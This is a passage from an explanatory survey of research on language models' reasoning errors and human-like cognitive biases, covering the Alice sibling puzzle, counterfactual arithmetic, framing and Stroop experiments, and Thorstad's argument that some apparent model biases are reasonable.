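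Song and colleagues attribute part of this order sensitivity to the architecture. The network processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes each rule without information from later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model writes its proof after reading the complete list. GPT-4-turbo also did slightly better with reversed rules than with shuffled ones, while PaLM 2-L did worse, so models that process text from left to right can respond differently to the same change in order.

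Shuffling the rules does add searching. When the rules follow the order of the proof, the solver can go straight down the list, but when they are shuffled, it has to search the list again at every step. A solver trying to save effort might skip the search, but making up a missing fact is a poor way to save effort because it makes the proof worthless. The scores in the table can't show whether the errors go away when a model has room to search, because all four models came out before reasoning models.

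The same team also reordered the sentences within 220 problems from GSM8K. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, uses half of the remaining bills after he gets home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The last sentence before the question adds that he lost ten bills on the way home. He lost them before using any, so he ends up with 240 bills, but one model subtracted the ten at the end and answered 290. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.3% to 51.8%.

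Those drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To find candidates for rewriting, the team tried different orders of a problem's sentences until one made a model fail. This is a good way to find weak spots, but it favors orders that cause failure over typical ones.

People also prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion from each one as they read. According to Chen and colleagues, psychologists found that order affects people on some harder inferences but not on simple steps of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The puzzles use only these simple steps. But the psychologists varied whether the rule or the fact came first and did not ask anyone to work through twelve shuffled rules, so their result doesn't show that people would do better than GPT-4-turbo on the same puzzles.

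### Alice and her brother

Some experiments test one very simple problem many times instead of using a large collection of problems. The question about Alice's brother, who has one more sister than Alice does, comes from *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested each model at least 30 times on each of four versions with different numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time on average and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while many other models scored close to zero.

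Accuracy differed greatly between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. It answered each version 60 times, so chance variation has a standard deviation of at most 6.5 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference. Most models also usually gave the same wrong answer to the version with four sisters. They answered four, which leaves out Alice herself, so a majority vote over many attempts would have repeated the error.

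Difficult arithmetic does not cause the failures, since no answer is larger than seven. Nezhurina and colleagues also kept the family and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed completely on the original question answered these almost perfectly. The total number of girls equals the number of sisters Alice's brother has, so the models could do the sum and identify Alice as a girl, but they failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

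Two of the four versions mention Alice's brothers first and two mention her sisters first, although the study describes the numbers as the only change. The order may therefore have contributed to the swings. A later problem about circles of colleagues avoids this by varying only one number. On that problem, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right less than 60% of the time when Alice had six female colleagues and more than 80% of the time when she had one.

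Adding the sentence "Alice is female" helped many of the models and raised the average scores, although the original problem already calls Alice "she". The large differences between versions of the problem remained. Because three redundant words can reduce the original error, it is hard to explain that error as a result of saving effort. The models could use a better method but did not do so reliably.

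Newer models may have seen a published problem in training, which is known as contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out shortly after the Alice problem became public, and it was right every time on three of the four versions. It did much worse on a similar problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. To see whether training on the original problem could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. The model then solved most versions of the original but still failed on the similar problem. Contamination is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for Claude's scores.

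Reasoning models make fewer of these errors but still make some. Unlike Claude, o1-preview almost always solved the original puzzle, the version with the relative and a harder puzzle about cousins. It had trouble only with the version about colleagues. The team's 2026 study found the same pattern. The improvement would be expected if some of the errors came from thinking too little, but reasoning models also differ from older ones in their training.

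Nezhurina and colleagues found that when the stronger models answered correctly, the steps they wrote were usually correct too. The experiment shows that these models could follow the correct reasoning, but that irrelevant features of the problem affected how often they did. The researchers do not conclude that the models cannot reason.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

A more drastic change keeps the general procedure but alters the rules it works under. In ordinary base-10 addition, 27 + 15 = 42. In base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 43. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. Adapting to this requires an understanding of carrying, because memorised base-10 sums give the wrong answer.

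Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to add in unusual bases, write programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse under the new rules. In a few cases, including addition, scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

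A model might fail only because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the team tested this separately, for example by asking which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full task under the new rule. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap with base 10 in most bases but did not close it.

The new rules may also make a task harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than in base 10. But difficulty does not explain why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they probably appear more often in training data. The models seem to have learned partly separate skills for the bases that were most common in that data.

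Wu and colleagues note that specialising in this way is reasonable for a system that mostly adds in base 10, but that a good system should also be able to use the general procedure when asked. They suspect, but did not test, that people do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short and catch up when they have time to check their work. Telling the models to think step by step usually helped but did not close the gap. Even with that instruction, though, a 2023 model has far less room to think than a reasoning model, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from a lack of ability and how much from a lack of effort.

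On most tasks the models still did better than guessing under the new rules, and the models that were best at the ordinary version were usually best at the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite on the same task. A drop in score is evidence that recitation contributed to the original result, and the remaining correct answers are evidence of a more general skill.

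## Experiments borrowed from human psychology

Psychologists have long studied how the wording of a problem affects people's answers. In a typical experiment, two groups get the same decision described in different words. If their answers differ, the wording has influenced them when it shouldn't have. Most of these experiments are short written questions, so researchers can give them to a model almost unchanged.

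### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. People have to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group chooses between programmes A and B, and the other between C and D:

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that no one will |
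| Loss wording | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will |

A and C are the same programme, because saving 200 of the 600 means that the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, which also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so neither choice is wrong on its own. A cautious person could choose A and C, and a bolder one B and D. But most people who see the gain wording choose A, and most who see the loss wording choose D. Psychologists call this shift a framing effect.

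Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave both versions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in March 2023. They repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. Of the five pairs of answers, four were A and then D, the pattern people usually show. Only Bard's August answers, A and then C, were consistent.

In its explanations, GPT-4 correctly calculated that the two options in each version had the same expected result. It then chose A because A was certain, and D because D offered a chance that nobody would die. In March, ChatGPT argued that 400 certain deaths would be "worse than Program D's worst-case scenario of 600 deaths", which gets the comparison backwards.

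A model that answered at random would choose A and then D one time in four, so four out of five is probably not luck. But with one answer per question, the test can't show how often each model switches. The prompts also contained hints of the human pattern. They included the instruction "imagine you are a human", and the loss version mentioned "a second group of subjects", a phrase that belongs in a report of the original experiment. A model could use these hints to give the usual human answers without having the bias itself.

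### Asking more than once

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments to test how it made decisions, searched for information, deliberated and reasoned about causes. According to *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024), GPT-3 did as well as people or better, but small changes in wording could make its performance much worse. This is probably because its training data included the original tasks.

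Binz and Schulz set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left it at the default and asked each question ten times. They gave seven models twelve tasks, most of them from Kahneman and Tversky's work, and sorted the 120 answers from each model by whether they were correct and whether they resembled human answers. These are the results, in per cent:

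| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Typical human error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 0.8 |
| Bard | 35.8 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 21.7 | 44.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
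| Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.8 |

Fewer than half of each model's errors were typical human errors. GPT-3.5 made the largest number of these, but they were only a third of its mistakes. The models were also inconsistent, often solving a task in one run and failing it in the next.

One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door, revealing a goat, and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, but many people think it makes no difference. Llama 2 7B gave the same wrong answer, even though its response had already stated that keeping the door would lose and switching would win. A test that recorded only the final answer would have counted this as a classic human mistake, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give it as an example of an error that is not human-like.

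Some of the models recognised this problem. GPT-4 named it in nine of its ten runs on the classic version, but in none of its runs on a reworded version that people find easier. The easier versions of tasks generally did not help the models as they help people. Of three tasks with both versions, only one became easier for most of the models. This may be because the models had seen the classic versions and their solutions many times in training. Recognising a task did not guarantee solving it, though. Llama 2 70B named the Monty Hall problem every time, but gave correct, well-reasoned answers to only 15% of the questions across all tasks.

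### Thirty biases at once

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generated new questions to avoid using famous ones in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each test has a control prompt and a treatment prompt that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. In one test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a resource to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two prompts in separate conversations, so it can stand in for both groups in a human experiment without having one prompt in view when it answers the other.

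The bias score is usually the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts, divided by the larger answer. A positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people do. Shifts from 40% to 80% and from 10% to 20% both score 0.5, while a shift from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. The scores are therefore better for comparing models on the same bias than for deciding which bias is strongest.

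The researchers chose the 30 biases discussed most in management research. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, with five tests per scenario for each bias, for a total of 30,000. The team checked 300 of the tests by hand and found only three with flaws that might affect the result. They then ran the tests on 20 models at a temperature of zero. This design shows how a bias varies across situations, but not how consistently a model answers when the same question is repeated.

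All 30 biases appeared in at least some models. Information bias, the tendency to seek more information even when it won't affect the decision, had the highest average score, at 0.54. Favouring one's own group, learning only from the cases that survived, and framing each averaged 0.41. On two tests, the models showed a strong bias in the opposite direction to people. People tend to stick with the status quo, and investors tend to hold on to losing shares and sell winning ones, but the models leaned towards change on both.

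Scores vary widely between models around these averages. GPT-4o scored 0.00 on favouring one's own group, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85. On loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.00 and WizardLM-2 8x22B scored 0.73. The claim that language models are loss-averse is therefore true of only some models.

### Nearly three million answers

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested fewer biases on more models. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, and software turned each into 25 variants by changing names, numbers and other details. Each variant came in five versions, from a bare question to a detailed prompt with background information. The 45 models gave about 2.9 million answers, partly because 20 of them ran at several temperatures.

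The proportion of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. Averaged over models and prompts, the biases ranked as follows:

| Bias | What it means | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype | 53% |
| Framing | Letting the description of an option decide the choice | 47% |
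| Overattribution | Explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Giving a loss more weight than an equal gain | 40% |
| Interpretation | Reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event | 39% |
| Anchoring | Relying too much on a number mentioned earlier | 37% |
| Availability | Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind | 17% |
| Confirmation | Favouring evidence for an existing belief | 12% |

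Malberg and colleagues also found that confirmation bias and availability were weaker than framing and anchoring. But the percentages in the table measure something different from Malberg's scores, because Knipper and colleagues used no control prompt. They counted how often a model gave the answer that a biased person would give. A model that chose at random from three answers, one of them biased, would appear biased a third of the time.

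Some of the answers counted as biased are also reasonable. In one example, one person is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. The example assumes that either is equally likely to be the therapist, so choosing the person in the shirt counts as representativeness bias. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. The 53% at the top of the table is probably too high for this reason.

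### Size and reasoning training

Knipper and colleagues found that larger models were less biased, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues, however, found no clear link between a model's bias and its size or general ability.

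The difference in scoring may explain part of this disagreement. Very small models often answer badly for reasons unrelated to bias, and some of those answers count as biased when there is no control prompt to compare them with. A control prompt tends to cancel them out, because the model is equally erratic on both prompts. The smallest Llama model that Malberg and colleagues tested had a surprisingly low bias score, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of its tests.

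Training a model to reason had a large effect on framing. DeepSeek has released versions of two Qwen models with extra training on the written reasoning of its R1 model, which allows a fairly direct comparison. These are the proportions of biased answers:

| Model | Framing | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| The same size with R1 training | 17.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 30.6% |
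| The same size with R1 training | 13.5% | 22.0% |

The effect on other biases was mixed. On overattribution, the 14-billion model got worse with R1 training, going from 36.8% to 56.5%.

Performance on framing questions may have improved most because some of them have a right answer that takes one line of arithmetic. In one, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. A model that writes down that the first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time has solved the problem. The disease problem has no such answer because both programmes are equally good on average, and GPT-4 changed its choice even after doing the calculation.

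As with the puzzles about Alice's family, the improvement may come from more effort or from other effects of the training. The study also tested older models, the newest of which, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in the first half of 2025.

### How much depends on the prompt

How often a bias appears can depend on how the prompt presents the question. When Knipper and colleagues added detail to their barest prompts, biased answers fell from 28% to 13% on the availability questions but rose from 33% to 48% on the overattribution questions. Some of the more detailed prompts explicitly asked for an objective or fair answer, so their results partly reflect how well a model follows that request.

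The order of the options can also strongly affect a model's choice. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on a combination of four existing question sets. On a set of opinion questions, all three picked the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. On another set, which asked them to compare two items, changing the order changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases and Qwen's in 66%.

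On judgment questions from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, the part of the prompt meant to cause bias moved the average answer by only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. These measures aren't directly comparable, and shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. Still, if a test always lists the "biased" option first, a model that prefers first options could easily appear to have a cognitive bias. Malberg and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the order in half of their tests.

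Huang and colleagues found that warning the models about a bias greatly reduced their preference for first options but made their answers to the judgment questions slightly less accurate. If the models were merely failing to apply a rule they could follow, the warning should have helped with both.

### Naming the colour of a word

In the Stroop task, people see colour names printed in a different colour and have to name the colour of the ink. For the word RED in blue ink, the right answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic that people slow down when the word and ink don't match, but they make few mistakes, even on long lists.

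Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan found that models became less accurate on the Stroop test, which asks for the colour a word is printed in rather than the colour it names, as the lists of words grew longer. They first posted their results as a preprint, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), and published the full study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. GPT-4o named the right colour for 91% of mismatched words on lists of five, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of forty, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped almost to zero. The team reported similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, models that are now more than a year old.

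The models did well on long lists when word and colour matched, and they read the words almost perfectly, so length alone didn't make them fail. But neither result shows that they could identify the colours in a long list, because reading the word also gives the right answer when the two match. Asking for the ink colour of words such as TABLE and HOUSE would test this, since reading them gives no clue to the colour.

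Patel and colleagues conclude that the transformer, the network design behind these models, is fundamentally limited in resolving such conflicts. TechRadar's report, *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (Allan, 2026), said the research was causing controversy on Reddit. Two other studies of attention are more useful for judging the claim about transformers.

One of these experiments supports the idea that models have trouble ignoring distractions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) asked models to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. They were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% accurate when those letters called for a different one. People get about 93% to 96% of the conflicting strings right.

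*CogBattery* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the network design is to blame. In its text version of the Stroop task, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models gave the word instead of the colour on 38% of mismatched items, compared with 4% for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the gap with people shrank to 9 percentage points, and only four showed it. On a separate test of holding back a response, none of these nine responded when they shouldn't have, while people did so 21% of the time. A limit built into the design should not shrink so much with size, although these results don't show how the larger models would do on a list of forty words.

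The wording of the instructions also affects the results of these tests. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), one model named the ink colour correctly 31% of the time with one instruction and 60% with another. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words new meanings and measured how much the old meanings interfered. The interference was nearly twice as strong when the new meaning was a rule in a game as when it came from a technical document.

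### Looking for the cause

A model may give the same answer as a biased person for a different reason. In the disease problem, it might be repeating human answers from its training data, reacting to the words "saved" and "die", or failing to work out that 200 saved means 400 dead. If the story and numbers change, a memorised answer should become less common, while a reaction to the words should persist. If the model skipped a step, more reasoning should help.

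Another approach is to examine the network's internal activity. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use this activity to distinguish two kinds of prompt. Their first probe was more than 99% accurate, but they realised it was only detecting whether the prompt contained a warning against bias. They then added advice to both kinds of prompt, recommending a mental shortcut in one and warning against it in the other. The new probe was 97.8% accurate, but it too may have been detecting the difference in advice rather than the bias.

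The team also subtracted the pattern corresponding to the bias from the network's activity while it answered, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. For Qwen, however, subtracting the pattern for judgment biases lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 19 points. Subtracting random patterns reduced bias almost as much; the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. If nearly any disturbance of the network reduces bias, the reduction is weak evidence that the researchers found its cause.

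## Whether apparent biases are errors at all

A researcher who calls an answer biased needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be. That idea can be wrong, as it was in the test that counted an answer as biased if it used two people's clothes to guess which of them was the therapist. David Thorstad thinks such mistakes are common. His manuscript *Cognitive bias in large language models* examines three biases that computer scientists reported in 2022 and 2023 and argues that the models' answers may have been reasonable in each case.

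Thorstad argues that, by the right standard, many of the models' answers were not errors in the first place. This is a bolder claim than the usual excuse from bounded rationality, which accepts that errors occur but justifies them by the time or effort saved, as when a shopkeeper checks only large banknotes because catching every forgery would take too long. Thorstad's defence mostly doesn't rely on such savings.

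### Borrowing the human standard

When psychologists call an answer biased, most mean that whoever gave it broke a rule of good reasoning. Many philosophers doubt that such rules apply to a language model, which may lack consciousness, unified agency or any understanding of the rules. Thorstad avoids this problem with a *surrogate account*, on which a model has a bias if the same behaviour would be a bias in a person. In one experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors, and later remembered it as having more women than men. On this account, if that is a bias in people, a model that gives the same answer under similar conditions has the bias too.

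The surrogate account also implies that if psychologists were wrong to call some human response a bias, computer scientists are wrong to call the same response a bias in a model. Thorstad considers the objection that models might be subject to completely different standards from people. He replies that tests designed for people would then be a poor way to look for bias in models, so the researchers who used those tests can't rely on this objection.

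That weakens those researchers' case, but the requirement of "similar conditions" is hard to meet. Someone who has read a list of 39 actors has to remember it, while a model usually has the whole list in its input when it answers, so its miscounting is harder to excuse.

### Four cards

Thorstad's first case is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. In a version with playing cards, every card has an ace or a picture card on one side and a number on the other. Four cards on a table show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other.

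The logical answer is to turn the ace and the seven. The rule is false if the ace has anything but a two behind it, or if the seven has an ace behind it. Nothing behind the king or the two could break the rule. Far fewer than 10% of people choose correctly. Most turn the ace, but they are much more likely to also turn the two than the seven.

People do far better when the rule is familiar. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the vast majority correctly choose "beer" and "16". This is a content effect, meaning that an argument's subject matter changes how people judge it even when its logical form stays the same.

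The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people who turn the two are sensibly asking whether aces and twos go together in general, rather than looking for a card that breaks the rule. They compare the hypothesis of *dependence*, that every ace has a two behind it, with that of *independence*, that an ace is no more likely than any other card to have one. The best card to turn is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about which is true.

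Suppose that one card in ten has an ace on one side, that one in five has a two on the other, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The initial uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Turning the ace can have two results:

- It reveals a two with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The probability of dependence rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.65 bits.
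- It reveals something else with probability 0.4. This rules out dependence and leaves no uncertainty.

The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so turning the ace yields 0.61 bits of information on average. The same calculation for the other cards gives the first column of figures below. The other two columns give the results when aces and twos are more common.

| Card turned | Aces 10%, twos 20% | Aces 50%, twos 60% | Aces 50%, twos 50% |
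|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Seven | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| King | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

When aces and twos are rare, the best pair to turn is the ace and the two, which people tend to choose. Turning the seven is usually uninformative, because it probably has no ace behind it whether or not the rule holds. But when aces and twos are common, the best pair can be the ace and the seven, which is the logical answer. Oaksford and Chater therefore assume that people treat both properties as rare, which they think is reasonable because most properties have many alternatives.

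The calculation also treats the four cards as a sample from a larger pack. If the rule covers only the cards on the table, turning over the card that shows a two is useless, because nothing on its other side could break the rule.

### How Chinchilla chose

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave new versions of the card task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The model had to choose a pair of cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Chinchilla did fairly well with realistic rules, such as a rule that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport. With arbitrary rules, such as "if the cards have a plural word, then they have a positive emotion", it did no better than chance.

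Thorstad argues that these results roughly fit Oaksford and Chater's theory, because Chinchilla rarely gave the logical answer and often picked the card corresponding to the two. He thinks anyone who accepts the theory for people should accept it for models too. He also suggests that models may be better able than people to do the complicated probability calculations the theory seems to require.

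The details of Chinchilla's errors fit Oaksford and Chater's account less well. People's errors mostly come from choosing the two instead of the seven. Dasgupta and colleagues found that in most conditions Chinchilla's errors were spread more evenly, so it also often chose the equivalent of the king instead of the ace. When aces and twos are rare, the king is the least useful card to turn, so someone following Oaksford and Chater's account would not choose it.

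Plural words and positive emotions are not obviously rare either. If half the cards have each property, as in the last column of the table, every card is equally informative and the theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Chinchilla's choices would then be as compatible with guessing as with the theory. The simpler explanation is that Chinchilla could not do the task with arbitrary rules.

Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla could reason logically once it understood what the researchers wanted. He describes five rounds of extra training, after which its answers moved closer to the logical ones. Dasgupta and colleagues actually put five solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The examples helped most with realistic rules. Accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low whichever examples the prompt contained, so there is little sign that Chinchilla had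 a logical method to switch to on the problems where Thorstad's defence is needed.

His argument works better for another task in the same study, making one-step inferences such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas". Without examples, Chinchilla did better than chance only when the correct conclusion agreed with the facts. After five examples about made-up objects, it was nearly perfect even when the correct conclusion was absurd. Apparently it could already make these inferences but had been completing sentences with believable conclusions instead of valid ones.

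Syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises, fell in between. Here is an invalid one:

> All students read.
> Some people who read are professors.
> Therefore some students are professors.

People usually see that this argument is invalid, but many accept it when "are professors" is replaced with "also write essays", because the conclusion is then believable. Chinchilla showed a similar bias. It labeled most arguments with believable conclusions valid and most with unbelievable ones invalid. Solved examples reduced the bias but did not remove it. Yet when the task was to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all possible conclusions, Chinchilla was right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made hardly any difference.

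One of Chinchilla's errors is hard to defend on any interpretation of the task. Dasgupta and colleagues altered realistic rules so that, for example, passengers leaving the US had to show a driver's licence instead of a passport. Chinchilla tended to choose cards as if the original rule were still in force. They suggest that people who read quickly might do the same, or take the change for a typo. That would make the mistake understandable, but the model would still have checked the wrong rule.

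A later version of the study added about a thousand human participants and several other models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and found broadly similar content effects in all of the models. Thorstad takes this kind of similarity as support for his programme. He argues that it would be surprising if people and language models, which are so different, made the same mistake independently, and less surprising if good reasons led both to the same answer. But the models' answers are not independent of people's, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that imitating human language may be enough to produce content effects.

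### Labels for drug interactions

Thorstad's second case is availability bias, here towards an answer that was common in training. Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained BERT, a small early language model, to read a sentence about two drugs and choose one of five labels. (Thorstad mistakenly names GPT-3 as the model in the manuscript.) Four labels describe kinds of interaction between the drugs, and the fifth is "no interaction", which accounts for 85.2% of the labels in the full data set.

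To measure bias, Lin and Ng took 100 sentences and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model could only guess, and so would give each of the five labels 20% of the time. The bias score for a label is the distance between 20% and how often the model actually chose it. Adding 20 to the scores for "no interaction" therefore shows how often BERT gave that answer:

| Training examples | Bias score | Implied share of "no interaction" answers |
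|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67% |
| 25,296 (all) | 52.0 | 72% |

Thorstad objects that 20% is the wrong standard. A model that has learned that most pairs don't interact should expect the same of an unfamiliar pair, just as a doctor should first expect a cough to be a cold. The 20% also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, their unbiased model would answer "no interaction" 50% of the time without knowing anything more about drugs. Thorstad is right on both points, and the scores do not establish a bias.

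He then suggests that BERT relied too little on what it had learned, presumably because 72% is less than 85.2%. The table doesn't support this in general, since BERT gave the answer 98% of the time after 100 examples. The table also contradicts his description of the bias as increasing with the amount of training, because the score rises steadily only from 1,000 examples onwards.

Comparing these figures with 85.2% is a mistake in any case, because Lin and Ng counted only the label that BERT considered most likely. A reasoner who knew only that 85.2% of pairs don't interact would answer "no interaction" 100% of the time, since that would always be the most likely label. By this measure BERT was close to ideal after 100 examples, but it had learned little else by then. On ordinary sentences, it scored only about 12 out of 100 for recognising the four kinds of interaction, compared with 80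 after full training.

The test sentences also contained clues to their original class. Lin and Ng took 20 sentences from each of the five classes, so 80 of the 100 had originally described an interaction, and they left the non-medical words in place. In one sentence, a drug still "competes with" something. A careful reader could use such clues and might then answer "no interaction" much less than 85% of the time. Without knowing how informative the remaining words were, no one can tell whether 72% is too high or too low, so neither Lin and Ng's charge of bias nor Thorstad's suggestion of the opposite fault follows from the data.

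Lin and Ng also worried that BERT's most frequent mistake with interacting drug pairs in ordinary sentences, labelling them as not interacting, could hurt someone in medical use. Even a reasonable belief about how likely an interaction is does not determine the best answer when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Suppose a pharmacist knows only that 14.8% of pairs interact. Checking every pair is worthwhile if a missed interaction is more than about 5.8 times as bad as an unnecessary check (85.2 / 14.8). In that case, "no interaction" would be bad advice even though it is the most likely label.

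### Faulty code in the prompt

The last of the three cases is anchoring on a piece of code instead of a number. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for it in two models that write programs, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, using a standard set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes what the program should do and gives some examples of correct results.

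Jones and Steinhardt inserted a faulty program before each problem. It typically began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then went wrong, for instance with a loop that printed each input instead of calculating anything. The prompt then gave the real problem and the same correct opening lines for the model to continue. The faulty program consistently lowered both models' accuracy. When the prompt included at least one correct line, between 32% and 61% of Codex's solutions contained the loop from the faulty program. Many of these solutions also included parts of a correct one, so Codex was not simply copying.

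Thorstad defends the models with two main arguments. First, the faulty program was relevant to the task, since it was designed to resemble a correct solution and often contained part of one. Using relevant information is no more a bias than considering the asking price when valuing a house. Second, the models had learned mostly from code that wasn't written to mislead, so they had no reason to treat the program as a trick. A reader of a research paper similarly assumes that its author isn't lying about the studies it cites.

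These points explain why a model would pay attention to the faulty program, but not why it would keep the fault, since the description and examples in the same prompt showed that the user didn't want the inputs printed. Thorstad accepts that relying too heavily on relevant information would be a bias, but says that Jones and Steinhardt did not try to prove that the models did so. The best evidence would come from problems that a model solved without the faulty program and failed with it, because the rest of the prompt had been enough for the model to find the answer. The overall drop in accuracy implies that there were such problems.

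Relevance is a weaker defence in another of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments. This time the inserted program was for a different problem and contained only one line, such as one that raises a "not implemented" error. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and it repeated the line in 91.7% of its solutions. Jones and Steinhardt point out that in real code collections, one unfinished program may often follow another. Codex may therefore have predicted well how such a file would continue, but its output would have been useless to someone who had asked for a working program.

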